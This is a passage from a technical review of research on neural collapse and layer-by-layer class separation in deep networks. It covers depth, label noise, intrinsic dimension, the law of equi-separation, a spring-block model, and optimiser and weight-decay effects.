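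Ben-Shaul and Dekel follow only the nearest-class-mean rule and don't measure spread. They conjecture that, once the training error has reached zero, the mismatch at each layer is at least as high as at the next, on both training and test data. Their plots, which have one line per layer over the training epochs, show that deeper layers have lower mismatch, but not whether the decline from layer to layer is gradual or sudden. The same ordering appears in BERT, at the embedding layer and eleven hidden layers, on four tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another. This is useful evidence that the ordering isn't limited to images, though the test is mild because each task has only two classes.

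They also tried to strengthen the pattern by adding a penalty to the loss on the distance between each example and its class mean at the later layers. The mismatch fell at almost all layers. Test accuracy at the end of training rose from 54.11% to 56.65% on STL-10, but only from 99.61% to 99.69% on MNIST and from 93.82% to 93.88% on FashionMNIST. They describe searching for the penalty's settings on the test set, which probably inflates the results.

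### Larger networks and harder data

Zhou and colleagues studied ResNets up to ResNet-152 and Swin Transformers with up to 48 blocks. They also included ImageNet, computing the measures on test images. None of the three earlier surveys covers ImageNet or a ResNet deeper than ResNet-50. Zhou and colleagues also trained a linear probe at each block.

Zhou and colleagues' measure improves with depth on all three datasets, more slowly on harder ones. The final layers reduce the class-distance normalised variance faster than the early ones do, which seems to contradict Parker. Zhou and colleagues compare the slopes with the constant factor per layer that He and Su reported for smaller networks, so their claim is about factors. The surveys conflict if Parker also means factors, but both can be right if Parker means amounts. Both surveys include ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where Zhou and colleagues find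 a roughly constant factor per layer, while Parker's curves for most networks and datasets level off. The difference in weight decay could explain this.

In the deeper ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the curve has three parts. The within-class spread falls in the early layers, barely changes in the middle, and falls again in the last layers. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 all have this plateau and ResNet-18 does not. Extra depth mostly lengthens the plateau and adds almost nothing to test accuracy:

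| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.72% | 74.52% |
| ResNet-50 | 95.55% | 75.91% |
| ResNet-101 | 95.58% | 75.93% |
| ResNet-152 | 95.58% | 76.01% |

Zhou and colleagues suggest that this explains why other researchers could delete middle layers from large language models with little loss in performance. That is a reasonable guess, but Zhou and colleagues removed no layers themselves, and an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 is very different from a language model.

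On ImageNet, the layers that compress each class's features most also raise probe accuracy most. But on the CIFAR datasets, the last layers of the ResNets keep compressing features while probe accuracy improves little, a pattern other researchers call a tunnel.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the plateau to networks having more capacity than the dataset requires. The VGG networks, which have 13 to 19 layers, fit this explanation reasonably well. They show an almost constant factor per layer on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the factor is weaker in the deeper networks.

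The Vision Transformers fit less well. On CIFAR-10, the small and base versions never get close to 100% training accuracy, and their curves fall steadily without a plateau. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that the networks are too limited for the dataset. But on ImageNet, a far harder dataset, the same kind of network compresses less in its middle layers, which is supposed to be a sign of spare capacity. The difference may depend on how well an architecture suits a dataset, or how much data it has to learn from, rather than simply on capacity. Their comparison of ResNets and Swin Transformers suggests the same. ResNet layers compress the classes more on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, even though the Swin blocks have twice as many parameters, while Swin layers compress them more on ImageNet.

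The geometry of the class means follows a similar course, except that NC2 plateaus on ImageNet but not on CIFAR. Zhou and colleagues attribute the ImageNet plateau to the large number of classes, which spreads the means so evenly that NC2 is barely sensitive to small changes.

### When the labels or images are wrong

Real datasets contain mistakes, and a large classifier can fit wrong labels perfectly. Zhou and colleagues trained ResNets and Swin Transformers on CIFAR-10 with some of the labels shuffled, and on CIFAR-10N, where human annotators got 9%, 17% or 40% of the labels wrong. When features are grouped by the labels used in training, the within-class spread still falls with depth, but it is higher at every layer when more labels are wrong.

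To find the layers where a network memorises wrong labels, they divide the class-distance normalised variance on the clean data by its value on the noisy data. A ratio above 1 counts as memorisation. For example, if a layer places the mislabelled images among the examples of their wrong classes, the noisy grouping is tight, with a value of 0.1, say, while the clean grouping is looser, at 0.2, so the ratio is 2.

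In the ResNets, the ratio rises with depth and passes 1 in the final layers, and deeper ResNets reach higher values. In the Swin Transformers, it stays below 1 at every layer, and depth lowers it. Probes on clean test images show a similar pattern. Label noise makes little difference to the early layers, but as the noise increases, accuracy falls in more of the later ones. The last layers of these networks pull examples towards whatever label they had in training, so strong compression there does not guarantee that a network has learned the right classes.

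Adding Gaussian noise to the images reverses the comparison between architectures. The memorisation ratio falls in the first layers and then climbs, and deeper Swin Transformers now memorise more, while extra depth makes little difference to the ResNets. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to convolution, which smooths out pixel noise before it reaches the later layers. Their abstract's claim that Transformers are more robust to memorisation therefore holds for wrong labels but not for noisy images.

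### Networks that predict numbers

Neural collapse is defined in terms of classes, but many networks predict continuous quantities. In *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, Rangamani and Unal (2026) asked whether something similar happens below the last layer of such networks. Their tasks included imitating the control of simulated robots, predicting a simulated car's speed and steering angle from images, and estimating people's ages from photographs. They used eight-layer fully connected networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34.

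Regression has no class means, so the four conditions were replaced. The new ones use the t directions in which a layer's features vary most, where t is the number of values in the target. The first condition is that the share of variance outside these directions, which replaces the within-class share, is close to zero. The second is that the features inside these directions are arranged like the targets, up to rotation and scale. The third is that those features line up with the strongest input directions of the layer's weights. The fourth is that a linear map from the features predicts the targets about as well as the whole network does.

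All four conditions appear together in the last several layers on each task, not only at the output. In some cases, these layers compress the features to fewer dimensions than the target nominally has. One dataset's four target numbers are timings of the same matrix multiplication and nearly copies of one another, and the collapsed layers reduce the features to about one direction. On synthetic data with ten target numbers that depend on only two underlying variables, the features reduce to two directions.

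Collapse required enough weight decay. On the driving data, a ResNet-18 collapsed with a weight decay of 0.005 but not with 0.0005 or less, although its error was low at those smaller values. With too much weight decay, the network collapsed but predicted badly. The result supports the view that depthwise compression isn't just a side effect of having classes, though Rangamani and Unal have no theory for the layers below the last. Differences in weight decay may also be one reason surveys of classifiers disagree.

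### The dimension of the features rises before it falls

In 2019, before anyone had named neural collapse, two groups found that the intrinsic dimension of a trained classifier's features first increases with depth rather than shrinking steadily.

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, used an estimator called TwoNN. For each data point it takes the distance to the second-nearest neighbour and divides it by the distance to the nearest, which gives a ratio μ of at least 1. If the points lie on a d-dimensional surface with roughly constant density nearby, μ has the probability density d·μ^−(d+1). Maximising the likelihood over N points gives

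d = N / Σᵢ log μᵢ.

In d dimensions, the median ratio of the second neighbour's distance to the first's is then 2^(1/d). The second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first on a curve, 1.41 times as far on a surface, and only 1.007 times as far in a hundred dimensions. Estimates of high dimensions therefore depend on tiny differences in this ratio, and Ansuini and colleagues treat any value above about 20 as a lower bound.

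"Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks" (Ansuini et al., 2019) estimates how many variables are needed to describe the features at each layer. It covers 14 networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to ResNet-152, using 500 images from each of the seven largest categories and measuring each category separately. In nearly all the networks, this dimension rises steeply, peaks, and then falls steadily, a shape the paper calls a hunchback. In the VGGs and ResNets it peaks at 100 to 120, about 20% to 40% of the way through the network. By the output it has often fallen to about ten. The rise is much weaker in AlexNet and absent in a small network trained on MNIST.

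In an untrained VGG-16, the dimension barely changes from layer to layer. Training raises it in the middle layers and lowers it in the last layer. Across the 14 networks, a lower dimension at the last hidden layer went with lower test error (a correlation of 0.94). When a network is trained on MNIST with shuffled labels, the dimension grows through the second half of the network instead of falling.

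Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, found the same rise and fall with two other estimators of dimension, one for nearby points and one for the overall shape. They measured each class separately in a convolutional network on FashionMNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. Most of the reduction in dimension came from the weight matrices. Early convolutional layers tended to raise the dimension. The ReLU function also tended to raise it, by a factor of 1.16 ± 0.19, so it may have no effect in some cases.

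Unlike Ansuini and colleagues, they found that local dimension could rise with depth even in an untrained network. In their ResNet it rose almost steadily before training, and training then lowered it in the final layers. So part of the rise in the early layers may come from the architecture.

They also proposed a reason for the fall. Stochastic gradient descent estimates each step from a small batch of examples, which makes the weights jitter. If the output weights have random noise of variance σ², the expected squared error is the ordinary error plus a penalty proportional to σ² Σ‖h‖², where Σ‖h‖² is the total squared length of the features. The network can shrink features without losing accuracy only in directions that its output doesn't depend on, so over time the features vanish in those directions. In a seven-layer network on FashionMNIST, adding noise to the weights during training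 made the dimension fall further, as expected. The argument covers only two layers and is extended to deep networks by analogy.

Rangamani and colleagues found the same hump in the within-class stable rank of the networks they had checked for neural collapse. Stable rank ignores curvature, as does the number of principal components needed to capture 90% of the variance. Ansuini and colleagues measured that number at each layer and found that its curve over depth looked much the same before and after training. Some of the hump in stable rank could therefore exist before training.

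### Why classes can separate while the dimension rises

The rise in estimated dimension is odd because a layer made of the usual components cannot increase the true intrinsic dimension of the data. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) proved this in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, using the fact that such a layer is *Lipschitz*, meaning that it can increase the distance between two points by at most some fixed factor. For example, it can bend and stretch a curve but can't turn it into a surface. The same holds if each class lies on its own separate surface, and they confirmed that the estimates still rise in a ResNet-34 when computed separately for each category. They conclude that the published curves don't track the true dimension, even in relative terms.

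The best explanation for the measured rise in dimension concerns the scale at which the estimators work. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) notes that if one coordinate of the data is stretched by a large factor, the estimate drops to one whatever the true dimension is. Ansuini and colleagues had already tested this idea. They added a random brightness to each MNIST image, the same for all its pixels, which stretched the data along one direction and cut the measured dimension of the input from about 13 to about 3. The small network that had shown no rise on ordinary MNIST showed one on these images, and still reached about 98% accuracy. On this account, the early layers remove large variations that are irrelevant to the class, such as brightness, and the estimator can then detect the smaller ones.

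This also explains how the classes can separate at the same time. Suppose two classes of 1,000 images each have two features. Brightness varies evenly over a range of 10,000 in both classes. The other feature has a range of 1, centred on +1 for class A and −1 for class B. Within a class, neighbouring points are about 10 apart in brightness, far more than the other feature's range, so the estimator gives each class a dimension close to 1, as it would for a line. Suppose a layer then divides the brightness by 10,000 and moves the centres of the two classes to +2 and −2.

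| | Before the layer | After the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Measured dimension of each class | about 1 | about 2 |
| True dimension of each class | 2 | 2 |
| Trace ratio | 8.3 million | 0.04 |
| Fuzziness | 0.083 | 0.021 |

The measured dimension doubles while the classes become far better separated on both measures. Dimension does not measure how far a class spreads in each direction, so a class can shrink towards its mean while the little variation that remains spreads more evenly across more directions.

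*Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* (2021) treats the features of each ImageNet class as a cloud of points and tracks these clouds through GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014. The radius of the clouds shrinks steadily from layer to layer, and the centres of different classes become less correlated. Both changes make the classes easier to separate.

*Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) measures how strongly the activations of each pair of units correlate, for one class at a time. In the terminal phase of training, these correlation patterns become more variable within each class, even as the features themselves collapse. A correlation, like a dimension, doesn't depend on the size of what it measures, so it can keep changing in features that have almost stopped varying, which may explain the result.

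## Whether each layer compresses by the same factor

The surveys disagree about which layers do most of the separating. He and Su proposed that all layers contribute equally, in the sense that each improves the separation by the same factor. They call this the *law of equi-separation*.

### The law and the evidence for it

Let D₀ be the separation fuzziness of the raw training images and D_l the fuzziness after l layers. The law is

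D_l ≈ ρ^l D₀,

where the decay ratio ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that is the same for every layer of a given network. Taking logarithms gives log D_l ≈ log D₀ − l log(1/ρ), so a plot of log D against depth is a straight line. The ratio isn't a universal constant. It varies with the depth of the network, the architecture, the dataset and the length of training.

He and Su's main test used fully connected networks with 4, 8 and 20 layers, most of them 100 units wide. They trained each depth with three optimisers for 600 epochs, making nine networks in all, on only 1,000 Fashion-MNIST images shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. The correlation between log D and the layer number ranged from −0.997 to −1.000, where −1 means a perfectly straight falling line.

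In the 20-layer network trained with the optimiser Adam, each layer multiplied fuzziness by about ρ = 0.818, which halves it every ln 2 / ln(1/0.818) ≈ 3.45 layers. At the last hidden layer, the 19th, about 2% of the original fuzziness remains (0.818¹⁹ ≈ 0.022). If the raw images had a fuzziness of 50, it would fall to about 12 after 7 layers, 3 after 14 and 1.1 after 19.

The correlations are high, but correlation is a lenient test of whether the steps are equal. If each layer of a 20-layer network lowered log D by slightly more than the layer before it, so that the last step was twice as large as the first, the correlation would still be about −0.996. A high correlation is easier to get in the 4-layer networks, where the line is fitted to only four points.

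He and Su also tried seven learning rates for each of the two versions of stochastic gradient descent and five for Adam, and kept the one that gave the best fit to the law in the last epoch. The nine correlations therefore show how well the law can hold, and a typical learning rate might give a worse fit. This is less worrying because, in another test, 9-layer networks trained at learning rates of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all showed the pattern. Three other researchers have also reproduced the experiments.

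The pattern held in several variations on the main test. He and Su tried CIFAR-10 (one colour channel, shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels), 32 × 32 pixel images with wider networks, and training sets of up to 5,000 examples. They also tried unbalanced data, with 500 examples in each of five classes and 100 in each of the other five. Fuzziness took more layers to halve with unbalanced classes, and could take more with larger training sets. The pattern also appeared, with more noise, when they computed fuzziness for one class at a time.

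In a further experiment, researchers kept the first 10 layers of a trained 20-layer network fixed and trained 5 new layers on top. The new layers formed their own straight line, but the overall curve looked quite different from that of a 15-layer network trained from scratch. This suggests that the equal factors come from training the layers together.

### How the line forms during training

Before training, fuzziness may rise from the first layer to the last. The lower layers then learn to reduce it sooner than the upper ones. He and Su observed this in an 8-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, where the ratio D_{l+1}/D_l settled earlier at the lower layers. The upper layers caught up once the lower ones had learned useful features.

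This result is compatible with Hui and colleagues' finding that the last hidden layer collapses first and most, because the two findings concern different quantities. The fuzziness at the last hidden layer reflects the product of all the reductions below it, so it can be the lowest in the network even if that layer itself contributes little.

In the 20-layer network on Fashion-MNIST, the straight line appeared at about epoch 100, with a correlation of −0.996. It then stayed straight but became steeper as ρ kept falling until the network converged. Fuzziness at the last hidden layer didn't settle until after epoch 400, and He and Su conclude that the law appears before neural collapse. They cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 200 and 400, and the second cut may have made the features settle, so the exact timing is less informative than it looks. The order is still plausible, because equal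 factors require only that fuzziness shrink by the same proportion at each layer, while collapse requires fuzziness at the last hidden layer to approach zero.

### Where the fit weakens

The law is clearest in fully connected networks, and how well it holds elsewhere depends on the design.

| Network | Unit of depth | Fit to a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, with batch normalisation | Layer | Very close |
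| Fully connected, without batch normalisation | Layer | Often unclear |
| AlexNet and VGG13, modified | Layer | Close |
| VGG11 to VGG19, several standard versions | Layer | Approximate |
| Small residual networks | Block | Close |
| ResNet-18 | Block | Less clear |
| DenseNet161 | Block | Close |
| BERT | Layer | Absent |

*Batch normalisation* rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and spread over each batch of training examples. Without it, He and Su had trouble training the networks, and even those that trained well often showed no clear line. The law therefore depends on batch normalisation, which many classifiers use but the definition of fuzziness does not require.

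For convolutional networks, He and Su got a straighter line by changing the filter sizes and the number of channels. Their plain convolutional networks, which had no pooling layers, showed the pattern with 64 channels on Fashion-MNIST and 16 on CIFAR-10, but had much higher fuzziness at the last layer than the other networks. They write that the law needs "a delicate balance" among such settings. The law is therefore a weaker regularity in convolutional networks than in fully connected ones, which needed little tuning beyond the learning rate.

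In residual networks, the result depends on what counts as a layer. He and Su found that blocks of three layers reduce fuzziness more than blocks of two. A network that mixes both kinds, as one of their examples does, should therefore not reduce fuzziness by exactly the same factor at every block.

The evidence on ResNet-18 is mixed. He and Su found the law less pronounced there than in shallower residual networks, whereas Zhou and colleagues found a roughly constant factor in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The two groups used different measures, and Zhou and colleagues trained on the full-size dataset. Zhou and colleagues attribute the plateau in deeper ResNets to spare capacity, but that can't be the whole reason, because He and Su's 20-layer network had far more capacity than 1,000 tiny images require and still produced a straight line. Skip connections may be part of the reason. A residual block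 can pass its input on almost unchanged by making its own contribution close to zero, which is harder for a plain layer. Neither group tested this explanation.

Nearly all of He and Su's results are for training examples. On test images from Fashion-MNIST, they found only what they call a "fuzzy version" of the law. An earlier study, *How deep is deep enough?* (2018), measured the separation of test examples in fully connected networks and found up to three stages. The classes first became less separated, over two layers on Fashion-MNIST and five on CIFAR-10, though not on the easier MNIST. Separation then improved quickly over five layers on all three datasets. The study used a different measure of separation, so it doesn't refute the law, but separation would not worsen in the early layers if every layer improved it by the same factor.

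The law failed for BERT, which He and Su retrained to classify sentences as positive or negative. It failed both when they represented each sentence by the features of its first token and when they averaged the features of all its tokens. They suspected that language models learn features of tokens instead of whole sentences, and later reported a similar law for language models based on how well each layer predicts the next token.

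### What follows for depth and robustness

He and Su argue that the law favours deep networks. A network with L layers, counting the final classifier, keeps a share ρ^(L−1) of the original fuzziness, which is small only if L is large or ρ is small. But this argument holds only if ρ stays the same as the network gets deeper, and He and Su found that it can rise. Their 20-layer networks ended with higher fuzziness than their 8-layer ones. An 8-layer network has seven reductions, so it needs a ρ of about 0.58 to match the 2.2% of the 20-layer example.

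The depth that gave the lowest fuzziness on training examples was 6 layers for MNIST, 10 for Fashion-MNIST and 12 for CIFAR-10. He and Su take this as a sign that harder datasets need deeper networks, which is plausible. But because fuzziness was measured on training examples and the images were tiny, these depths are a poor guide to which depth gives the best accuracy on full-size images. The law can't predict these depths either, because one has to train a network of each depth to find its ρ.

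The advice about width doesn't follow from a constant compression factor per layer either, though the observations behind it are useful. Networks with only 20 units per layer separated the classes poorly, and networks with wide lower layers and narrow upper ones worked better than the reverse.

The claim about robustness has a proof. Write r_l = D_l/D_{l−1} for the factor at layer l, so that the network's total reduction is the product R = r₁r₂…r_{L−1}. Suppose a disturbance of the weights adds the same small amount ε to every factor. To first order, R changes by

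ε R (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_{L−1}).

For a fixed R, the sum in brackets is smallest when all the factors are equal, by the inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means. For example, two layers can reduce fuzziness to 1% with factors of 0.1 and 0.1, or with 0.5 and 0.02. Adding 0.01 to each factor gives 0.11 × 0.11 = 0.0121 in the first case and 0.51 × 0.03 = 0.0153 in the second, so fuzziness rises less when the factors are equal.

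The result depends heavily on the assumption that every layer's factor changes by the same amount. If the disturbance instead makes each factor 10% larger, both networks end at 0.0121 and equal layers have no advantage. He and Su concede that a uniform disturbance is unlikely in practice. They don't measure how disturbing the weights changes the factors in a trained network, and we would need that measurement to decide between the two cases. The proposition is also about fuzziness on training data, so it doesn't show that the network's predictions are more stable.

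He and Su also compared two 20-layer networks on CIFAR-10. They trained one normally and the other in two stages, first the lower 10 layers with the upper 10 frozen, then the reverse. Both reached 100% training accuracy with nearly the same loss. The normally trained network fitted the equal-factor law better (a correlation of −0.997, against −0.971) and had higher test accuracy (23.85%, against 19.67%). This is only weak evidence that following the law helps, because it comes from one pair of weak classifiers, in a task where guessing gives 10%, and training in stages could reduce accuracy for other reasons. He and Su also report that some networks with good test accuracy don't follow the law, so it isn't necessary for good performance, though further training can restore it with about the same or better accuracy.

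### A mechanical model of unequal layers

Theorists have since looked for the cause of the pattern. Gawade and colleagues prove that every layer compresses by the same factor in a class of linear networks. In *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks* (*Physical Review Letters*, 2025), Cheng Shi, Liming Pan and Ivan Dokmanić at the University of Basel treat equal compression across layers as one of several possible outcomes and ask which conditions lead to each.

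The experiments varied the non-linearity of the network's activation function and the amount of noise in training. The activation function was a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a fixed slope and leaves positive ones alone. It is linear at a slope of 1 and is the ordinary ReLU at a slope of 0. They increased the noise by corrupting the images and labels, raising the learning rate, using smaller batches, and using more *dropout*, which switches off a random subset of units at each step.

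All four kinds of noise had the same effect. With strong non-linearity and little noise, most of the separation happens in the later layers. As noise increases, the separation spreads evenly over the layers, which is He and Su's law, and then shifts to the early layers. Most of it also happens in the early layers when the network is close to linear and the noise is high. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10 and in convolutional networks.

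To explain it, the group compares a network to a row of blocks joined by springs. One end is fixed, and a force pulls on the other, representing the effect of the training labels on the network's output. Each spring represents a layer, and its extension represents that layer's share of the total separation. Friction between the blocks and the ground represents non-linearity, and random shaking represents noise.

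A chain of springs shows how friction makes the layers unequal. Suppose four identical springs are joined by three blocks, and a hand slowly pulls the last spring with a force of 10. Without friction, all four springs carry the full force and stretch equally. If friction holds each block back with a force of 2, the springs carry forces of 10, 8, 6 and 4, counting from the hand, so the nearest spring accounts for 36% of the total extension and the farthest for 14%. This corresponds to a network whose last layers do most of the separating. Shaking the chain lets the blocks slip past the friction, which evens out the forces.

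Shaking alone would only make the springs stretch equally, so it can't explain why the early layers sometimes compress features more than the later ones. The model therefore includes friction that is stronger in one direction than in the other. Random shaking should then gradually move the blocks in the direction with less friction, and if that is towards the hand, the springs near the fixed end stretch more than the rest.

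The researchers also demonstrated the idea with a folding ruler, pinned at one end and pulled by hand at the other. When they pulled it slowly and steadily, the outer sections opened and the inner ones barely moved. When they shook it while pulling, the sections opened evenly. *What a folding ruler can tell us about neural networks*, a news article from the university (Morsch, 2025), compares the slow pull to a network whose shallow layers separate the data. This reverses the researchers' own account, in which the outer sections represent the layers near the output.

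To test the chain against a real network, the researchers compared simulations of it with a network of seven hidden ReLU layers trained on MNIST. The chain reproduced both each layer's share at the end of training and how the shares developed. Shi told Morsch that the agreement was "almost uncanny".

The model is useful for predicting which way a change in training will shift the separation between classes. If a network's last layers do too much of the separating, a higher learning rate, smaller batches or more dropout should move some of it to earlier layers. However, the group chose the chain because it behaves like a network, and didn't derive it from a network's equations. Its agreement with experiments is good evidence that noise and non-linearity work against each other, but weaker evidence that friction and slipping describe what happens among the weights. The model also can't be used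 to calculate ρ from a network's design and data.

The spring-block model helps to explain why He and Su found such straight lines. The learning rate is one source of noise in the Basel experiments, so by choosing the learning rate with the best fit, He and Su may have tuned each network to the point where noise and non-linearity balance. The plateau in deep ResNets is harder to explain, because the early and late layers both compress more than the middle ones. A chain with the same friction and shaking at every block should compress more at one end or evenly throughout, so the blocks would probably have to differ along the chain to produce a plateau.

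## Experiments on depth, training settings and the parts of a layer

The surveys compare networks that differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell why one network compresses its classes earlier than another. The Basel group avoided this problem by changing only the noise or the activation function. Other researchers have done the same with depth, wrong labels, the optimiser and weight decay, and one group has studied the parts of single layers to find which one compresses the classes.

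### Adding layers

Galanti and colleagues tested whether a deeper network needs its extra layers to separate the classes. They compared networks by their *effective depth*, the lowest layer at which the nearest-class-mean rule misclassifies at most a fraction ε of the training examples, or the full depth L if no layer achieves this. If the rule's error at layers 1 to 6 is 30%, 12%, 4%, 1%, 0.2% and 0%, the effective depth is 4 for ε = 0.02 and 5 for ε = 0.005. On the training data, a nearest-mean rule could replace the layers above that point with almost no loss of accuracy.

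Galanti and colleagues trained plain convolutional networks made of identical layers, so that adding a layer changed only the depth. They kept the optimiser, the weight decay (0.0005), the learning-rate schedule and the 500 epochs the same. On CIFAR-10, with 400 channels per layer, every network with eight or more hidden layers had a nearest-mean accuracy of about 100% from the eighth layer up, which they count as an effective depth of 7. On each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks of different depths also had nearly the same effective depth for any given ε, averaged over five random starting points. They conjecture that each dataset has a threshold depth, beyond which extra layers don't change the effective depth.

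Galanti and colleagues found that effective depth doesn't grow as layers are added, which is hard to reconcile with the law of equi-separation. In He and Su's 20-layer example, each layer multiplied fuzziness by 0.818, so it took 12 layers to bring fuzziness below a tenth of its starting value. Under the same law, an 8-layer network that ends at the same fuzziness would get there in 5. If the nearest-mean rule starts to work at about the same fuzziness in both networks, effective depth should therefore grow with the number of layers. However, the experiments differ a lot, since Galanti and colleagues trained convolutional networks on full datasets, while He and Su mostly used fully connected networks on 1,000 small images. Effective depth is also too coarse to show whether compression continues in later layers.

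### Corrupting the labels

Galanti and colleagues replaced some of the training labels with random ones to vary the difficulty of a task without changing the images. They trained ten-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with 0%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the labels corrupted. The last hidden layer stayed separable in every case, but the layers below it became less so. At ε = 0.02, the effective depth was 5 with clean labels and 6 with 10% or 25% corrupted. On MNIST, where the networks had only 50 channels per layer, the effective depth at ε = 0.01 rose from 5 with clean labels to 10, the maximum for a ten-layer network, with 2% corrupted.

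The definition of effective depth explains much of the large jump on MNIST from so few bad labels. The error rate measures the rule's answers against the corrupted labels. If 2% of the labels are random, about a tenth of those are right by chance, so 1.8% of the images have wrong labels. A layer that sorts every image by the digit it shows would therefore have an error rate of 1.8%, which is too high for ε = 0.01. The effective depth is reached only at a layer where the network has memorised nearly half of the wrong labels, even if the lower layers treat the other images exactly as before.

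So the experiment mainly shows that memorisation happens in the late layers. This agrees with their other observation that, on test images, the nearest-mean rule at intermediate layers is less affected by corrupted labels than the full network is. It also fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that ResNets memorise wrong labels in their final layers.

### Changing the optimiser

Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every training step. *Coupled* weight decay adds λW to the gradient before the optimiser computes its step, where W is the weight and λ the strength of the decay. *Decoupled* weight decay shrinks the weights separately, and the optimiser computes its step from the gradient alone. The two are identical for plain gradient descent without momentum. They differ for Adam, which rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, and for Signum, which uses only the sign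 of the averaged gradient. Adam with decoupled decay is called AdamW.

The difference between coupled and decoupled weight decay is clearest in a sign-based optimiser without averaging. Suppose a weight is 1, the decay strength is 0.0005 and the gradient is −0.0002, which would push the weight up. Coupled decay adds 0.0005 to the gradient, giving +0.0003, so the optimiser moves the weight down by a full step. With decoupled decay, the optimiser moves the weight up by a full step, which the decay reduces by only 0.05%. Late in training, when gradients are tiny, coupled decay can therefore determine the direction in which a weight moves, while decoupled decay of the same strength has almost no influence.

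Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Adam and Signum, each with both kinds of weight decay. They trained two convolutional networks, ResNet-9 and VGG-9, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They ran each combination with three learning rates, six momentum values and six weight decay values, for a total of 3,888 runs. About 2,500 of these reached 99% training accuracy. All runs used a batch size of 128, 200 epochs and the same schedule for cutting the learning rate. They measured only the last layer.

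For each optimiser, the table shows the run with the lowest NC3 value among those above 99% training accuracy. Lower values mean stronger collapse.

| Optimiser | Weight decay | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | Coupled | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| SGD | Decoupled | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Adam | Coupled | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| AdamW | Decoupled | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that AdamW does not produce neural collapse. The table supports this only for NC3, the alignment of the classifier's weights with the class means. With AdamW, examples sit as close to their class means as with any other optimiser, and the class means are closest to the ideal frame. NC3 does seem to fail. If NC2 and NC3 both held, the final classifier's weight vectors would add up to zero, because the centred class means do, but under AdamW the size of that sum grew during training. Training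 for 2,000 epochs barely changed the result.

AdamW needed a weight decay of 5 for its best run, a hundred times the value in the other three. In one set-up modelled on the 2020 study, with a ResNet-9 on Fashion-MNIST, AdamW also left more spread within classes than Adam (an NC1 of 0.20 against 0.04). SGD likewise left more spread with decoupled decay than without it (0.26 against 0.05). Tight classes are therefore possible with decoupled decay, but harder to get.

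In another test, the group kept the total weight decay at 0.0005 and gradually shifted it from decoupled to coupled. NC2 and NC3 improved smoothly, while validation accuracy hardly changed. Two SGD runs with the same weight decay but different momentum (0.7 and 0.9) reached almost exactly the same training loss, yet their degrees of collapse clearly differed. NC4 held whenever training accuracy was close to 100%, whatever the other three measures did, so a working nearest-mean rule is weak evidence that a layer has collapsed.

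### How long collapse takes

In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) measured when collapse happens instead of how far it goes. The main experiments used fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST, with three random starting points per setting. Each network trained on cross-entropy for 200 epochs and then on squared error. Rupa counted a network as collapsed once the trace ratio at the last hidden layer fell below 0.01, and recorded the average length of the feature vectors at that point.

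| Varied | Value | Epoch of collapse | Feature length at collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 5 | 297 | 1.08 |
| | 7 | 340 | 1.11 |
| Units per layer | 128 | 383 | 1.24 |
| | 1,024 | 257 | 1.08 |
| Weight decay | 0.00001 | 380 | 1.04 |
| | 0.00005 | 290 | 0.98 |
| | 0.0001 | 297 | 1.08 |
| | 0.0005 | Never | – |

Wider networks collapsed sooner. Rupa also reports that the effect of depth isn't monotonic, because networks with three hidden layers collapsed fastest, at epoch 250, while those with two collapsed at epoch 273. But these shallow networks had to meet only a looser threshold of 0.05, which any network passes earlier. Of the two depths held to the stricter threshold, the deeper was slower, but two depths are too few to show a trend.

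The feature length at collapse barely varies in the table. Rupa tested whether reaching this length triggers collapse by multiplying the weights of the last hidden layer by 0.3, 1 or 3 at the start of the squared-error phase, which gave average feature lengths of 4.9, 16.2 and 48.7. In all three cases the length returned to between 1.05 and 1.10, and the networks collapsed at about the same time, between epochs 287 and 317, so the length doesn't control the timing. The length is likely stable because squared error fixes the target output for the correct class at 1, which largely sets the scale of the features.

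The characteristic length depends on the architecture and the data together. ResNet-20 collapsed at a length of 5.87 on MNIST but 1.52 on CIFAR-10. Lengths also varied from 1.03 to 3.26 across activation functions, but some of that range comes from the different thresholds. When four of the activations were compared at a threshold of 0.05, the range narrowed to between 1.33 (tanh) and 2.12 (GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU).

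All these timings depend on the switch to squared error. In one network trained on cross-entropy alone for 600 epochs, the trace ratio never fell below 0.076. ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 did not collapse under this schedule either, so the results cover at most ten classes.

### Weight decay acts differently on NC1 and NC2

Most of the evidence indicates that moderate weight decay helps NC1. Zhao and colleagues found that collapse needed some weight decay in training runs of practical length, though they can't rule out that it would eventually appear without any. In Rupa's networks, collapse was slowest with the weakest decay, and the strongest decay prevented it, with the trace ratio stuck at about 0.03.

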